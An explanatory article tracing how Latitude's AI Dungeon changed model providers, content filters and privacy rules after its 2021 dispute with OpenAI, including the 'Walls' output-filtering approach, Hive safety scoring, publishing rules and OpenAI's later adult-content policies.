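Latitude allowed some scenes that OpenAI's filter might block, such as a bloody sword fight. When a player typed a sentence, Latitude's servers added the recent story and sent everything to OpenAI. If the filter blocked it, Latitude's own model wrote the next passage under the new arrangement, whereas previously the player got none. Latitude warned that these replies would be slower, and they were probably also less well written, since its models were much smaller than GPT-3.

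This made false positives far less harmful even where the filter was no more accurate. Many players may not notice if a wrong flag slows a reply, but they will be furious if it blocks their story and perhaps leads to a stranger reading it.

Latitude's ban on sexual content involving minors stayed in force. The agreement freed players only from the parts of OpenAI's filter that were stricter than Latitude's rules.

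The agreement may also explain why human review could end that month. Latitude says OpenAI had required the review, and OpenAI had less reason to insist on it once its model no longer had to continue text that OpenAI objected to. This is an inference, because the AI Dungeon help page gives only players' privacy objections as the reason for ending the review.

### From one provider to several

Latitude then replaced the models themselves, starting with Griffin, the free one. It listed a new Griffin among its recent releases in an undated roadmap, which is probably from late 2021 because it looks back on "a rollercoaster of a year". The new Griffin was a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI had published in June 2021 for anyone to download. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but Latitude could run it without anyone's permission,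 as it had with GPT-2 in 2019.

The roadmap also promised a new Dragon, the model for paying subscribers. Latitude went to AI21 Labs for this, an Israeli company that sold access to its own large models, called Jurassic. According to AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), Latitude got in touch just after Jurassic-1 launched, which was in August 2021. Latitude was therefore looking for a replacement at about the time it reached its new agreement with OpenAI.

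One of the two reasons AI21 gives for the switch is that OpenAI's "policy of non-violence" ruled out quests, swords and fights. This fits the stricter filters that OpenAI required from May 2021, but it can't describe the whole partnership, because players had been fighting with swords on GPT-3 since 2020. AI21 was advertising its services, and its account of why the partnership failed is incomplete at best because it omits the dispute over sexual content involving minors.

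The other reason was cost. Latitude began with Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which at 178 billion parameters was about as large as GPT-3. After some experiments, it switched to Jurassic-1 Grande, which had 17 billion. The smaller model was cheaper and faster, and Latitude spent some of the savings on Hydra, which generated several replies and chose the best. Latitude later moved Dragon to Jurassic-2 Mid, a successor of the same size, according to its *What is Dragon?*.

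AI21 Labs' *Usage Guidelines* also prohibit child pornography, hate speech and the glorification of violent events, and allow the company to suspend a customer at any time. An application with more than 100 monthly users must let them report harmful text. But developers who follow the rules can serve the public without prior approval, which OpenAI had required in 2020, and the guidelines contain no general ban on adult sexual content. These terms suited Latitude's game better, though Latitude still depended on a provider's permission for its best model.

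The break with OpenAI did not last. In October 2023, Latitude's *Product Updates* announced that new subscribers would get ChatGPT by default instead of AI21's Dragon. Several bug fixes in the same update stopped players from combining ChatGPT with the game's "mature" setting. Players who wanted mature content had to choose another model, so the restriction affected only ChatGPT users, whereas a restriction from OpenAI in 2021 had affected nearly everyone in the game.

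By early 2024 Latitude was offering a wide choice of models. Its *AI Models and Change Log* dates the full release of two open models, MythoMax and Mixtral, to 16 January. On 20 February Latitude added OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as an experiment, together with another open model, Tiefighter. If OpenAI had withdrawn its models that spring, AI Dungeon would have kept running with fewer options.

Having several providers did not free players from every provider's rules, because developers also train some models to refuse certain requests. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* warns that a story may suddenly contain a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I can't continue". Latitude calls this a hallucination caused by "censored training data" and advises players to try again or adjust their instructions. "Hallucination" is an odd word for it, since such sentences often result from refusal training.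 Latitude can't switch off that training as it could a separate filter, but it can offer a different model.

### Where players could go

Players had begun looking for alternatives months before Latitude did. NovelAI, a new story-writing service, was built on GPT-Neo, an earlier open model from EleutherAI. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before NovelAI had released a test version. The largest GPT-Neo model had 2.7 billion parameters, less than a sixtieth as many as GPT-3, so these people were interested in a service that would probably write worse stories.

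Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the players Latitude lost. The 6,000 people who joined the Discord server are not a measure of it, because some were probably just curious or kept playing AI Dungeon, and other players may have quit without joining anything. Six thousand was a large membership for a product that did not yet exist, but small beside the 20,000 or more daily players that OpenAI had advertised for AI Dungeon.

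NovelAI operated without OpenAI, but its users still had to trust a company with their text. KoboldAI was free software that let people run open models on their own computers, so no provider or deployer could read their stories, filter them or close their accounts. This also meant that no company could stop the model from writing prohibited material. Users needed suitable hardware and some patience with setup, and they were limited to models their machines could run.

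These alternatives limited what any filter on GPT-3 could achieve. OpenAI could keep its own model from writing sexual stories about children, but by 2021 a determined person could download another. The company's rules still mattered more to most AI Dungeon players, though, because they wanted a game that worked without setup.

### The Walls approach

In 2022 Latitude adopted what it calls the Walls approach. It restricts what the AI can write, and does not punish players for what happens in private stories. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes the procedure:

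1. The player types an action, and the model generates several possible replies.
2. A filter checks the replies. If one fails, the game can show another.
3. If no reply passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue.
4. The player receives no flag, suspension or ban.

Generating several replies makes a false positive less likely to interrupt the story. Latitude doesn't publish its real figures, but suppose the filter wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable passages and the game generates three per turn. If the errors were independent, all three would be rejected in 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of turns, or eight in a million. The errors are probably related, because all three replies continue the same scene, so this would happen more often. Even then, the player would lose only a passage, whereas in 2021 they might have lost their account.

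Latitude does not penalize players under the Walls approach, which also addresses a complaint from 2021, when it banned some players for text the model had written. If the model now produces something prohibited, the filter discards it and the player may never know.

Players choose a Safe, Moderate or Mature filter setting, and must confirm that they are at least 18 to use Mature. A separate filter for sexual content involving minors stays on even at the Mature setting. Latitude has also replaced the misleading error message of 2021 with a pop-up notice that the story's content is not supported.

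Latitude uses an outside company, Hive, for the adjustable settings. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* explains that the old safe mode gave players too little control, and that some met uncomfortable scenes even with it on. The game now sends the model's output to Hive's software, which returns a safety score. If the score does not meet the player's chosen threshold, the game offers a different passage or reports a problem. Private text therefore still leaves Latitude, as it did before the Taskup leak. Latitude says that Hive deletes the text immediately, that nobody there looks at it, and that Hive does not train its models on it. These promises address what went wrong in 2021, but players have to take them on trust.

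Latitude also encrypts stored stories, which would make a stolen copy of the database much less useful. But its servers decrypt a story when a player requests it, and decrypt parts of it for the AI on every turn. This encryption alone would not have prevented the April 2021 exposure, because the servers did not check who was making a request.

### How private is private?

As of June 2026, Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff do not read a player's unpublished text unless the player gives permission while seeking support or submits it through a feedback feature called "Improve the AI".

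The safety settings page describes what looks like a third exception. When the filter for sexual content involving minors stops a story, a player who thinks it made a mistake can press a button to continue. Pressing it sends the story, without the player's name, for review so that Latitude can improve the filter. This seems to conflict with Latitude's statement elsewhere that humans never review such cases, though the review might be automated, or Latitude might regard pressing the button as permission. The players most likely to press it are those whose innocent stories the filter has interrupted, and the Taskup leak suggested that removing a name does not help much if the story contains identifying details.

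A more serious problem with the arrangement is that if nobody reads private stories, nobody notices when the filter misses something, and a person who keeps trying to produce prohibited material faces no consequences. Latitude concedes that the filter is not always accurate. As far as its published rules address the problem, Latitude's answer is that the restriction works on the AI, so the material should not appear in the first place.

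That is a reasonable answer when the filter works. Without penalties, Latitude can even make the filter stricter, because each false positive does a player so little harm. The policy may be right about privacy, but it gives up deterrence. Latitude also publishes no figures for how often prohibited text gets through, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

Its exact scope is unclear too. In its description of the procedure, Latitude says it blocks content that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* add content "suggesting" it. The difference could matter to someone like the player who told Vice about using the game to deal with childhood sexual assault. A story written for that purpose does not promote or glorify abuse, but a filter could easily treat it as suggesting abuse.

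### Rules for published stories, and Voyage

The rules are much stricter once a player publishes something. An AI tool rates scenarios (the starting points for other players' adventures) as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. Explicit sex between consenting adults is allowed as Unrated. Players who think a rating is wrong can ask for a human review.

Players cannot publish content on some subjects at any rating, including incest, bestiality, sexual violence and sexual content involving minors. The last category covers fictional characters and school settings, even if a player adds a note claiming that everyone is over 18. Moderators can change a rating, block publication or restrict a player's ability to publish, and can ban a player from the platform for particularly serious or frequent violations.

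In April 2021 the Discord user Wolfe predicted that Latitude would keep expanding its enforcement. Latitude now bans a long list of subjects in published work, and it was still revising the details in November 2025. But its rules for private play have hardly changed. In 2023 Latitude listed the same protections as it does now, including the promise of no flags, suspensions or bans.

Latitude now runs AI Dungeon alongside Voyage, a platform for role-playing games that it opened to everyone on 26 August 2026. Voyage's software tracks health, possessions and relationships so that the AI cannot simply forget them. Its backers include Google's AI Futures Fund and the image-generation company Midjourney, according to Latitude's *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*.

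The Walls approach also applies to private worlds on Voyage, but Voyage's publishing rules are stricter than AI Dungeon's. Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* prohibit publishing explicit sexual content and have no Unrated category for it.

### OpenAI's rules after the dispute

OpenAI was stricter at first. In November 2021 it banned all adult content from its API, including stories that harmed nobody, because it could not reliably separate adult content from harmful uses. Latitude had met the same difficulty with its word-based filter in April, but it continued to allow adult content and reduced the consequences of wrong flags. A ban was easier for a general provider like OpenAI to accept, since most of its customers were not selling open-ended fiction.

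The AI Dungeon dispute may have influenced the ban, but the timing alone does not prove it. OpenAI was opening its API to many more developers that month, which would have been a reason to simplify its rules anyway.

In March 2022 OpenAI published what it had learned from misuse of its models. It had worried a great deal about disinformation, but had also stopped people from using GPT-3 for purposes it had not expected to be so common, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

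That June, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and another provider, Cohere, jointly published principles for deploying language models. They called for high standards in the working conditions of people who review model output, and for holding outside vendors to clear standards too, such as letting workers decline a task. The principles did not address the risk of a reviewer leaking users' text, as had happened at Taskup.

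In its guidance, OpenAI now also asks developers to attach a user identifier to each request. It recommends a hash, a code computed from a username or email address, so that OpenAI does not receive either one. If one person breaks the rules, OpenAI can act against that person without cutting off the whole product. In 2021 Latitude had feared that OpenAI would shut it down over what some of its players wrote, and a system like this would have given OpenAI a milder option.

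It would also fit awkwardly with the Walls approach. Latitude promises that players face no consequences for private stories, but a provider that can identify individual users can impose consequences itself. If it did so automatically, false positives would again be a problem, and a player might not know which company had made the mistake.

OpenAI has since relaxed its position on adult fiction. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, allowed erotica in some creative contexts but prohibited sexual content involving minors in every context. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced plans to offer erotica to age-verified adults. This approach is close to Latitude's in April 2021, when it tried to block sexual content involving minors while still allowing other adult content.
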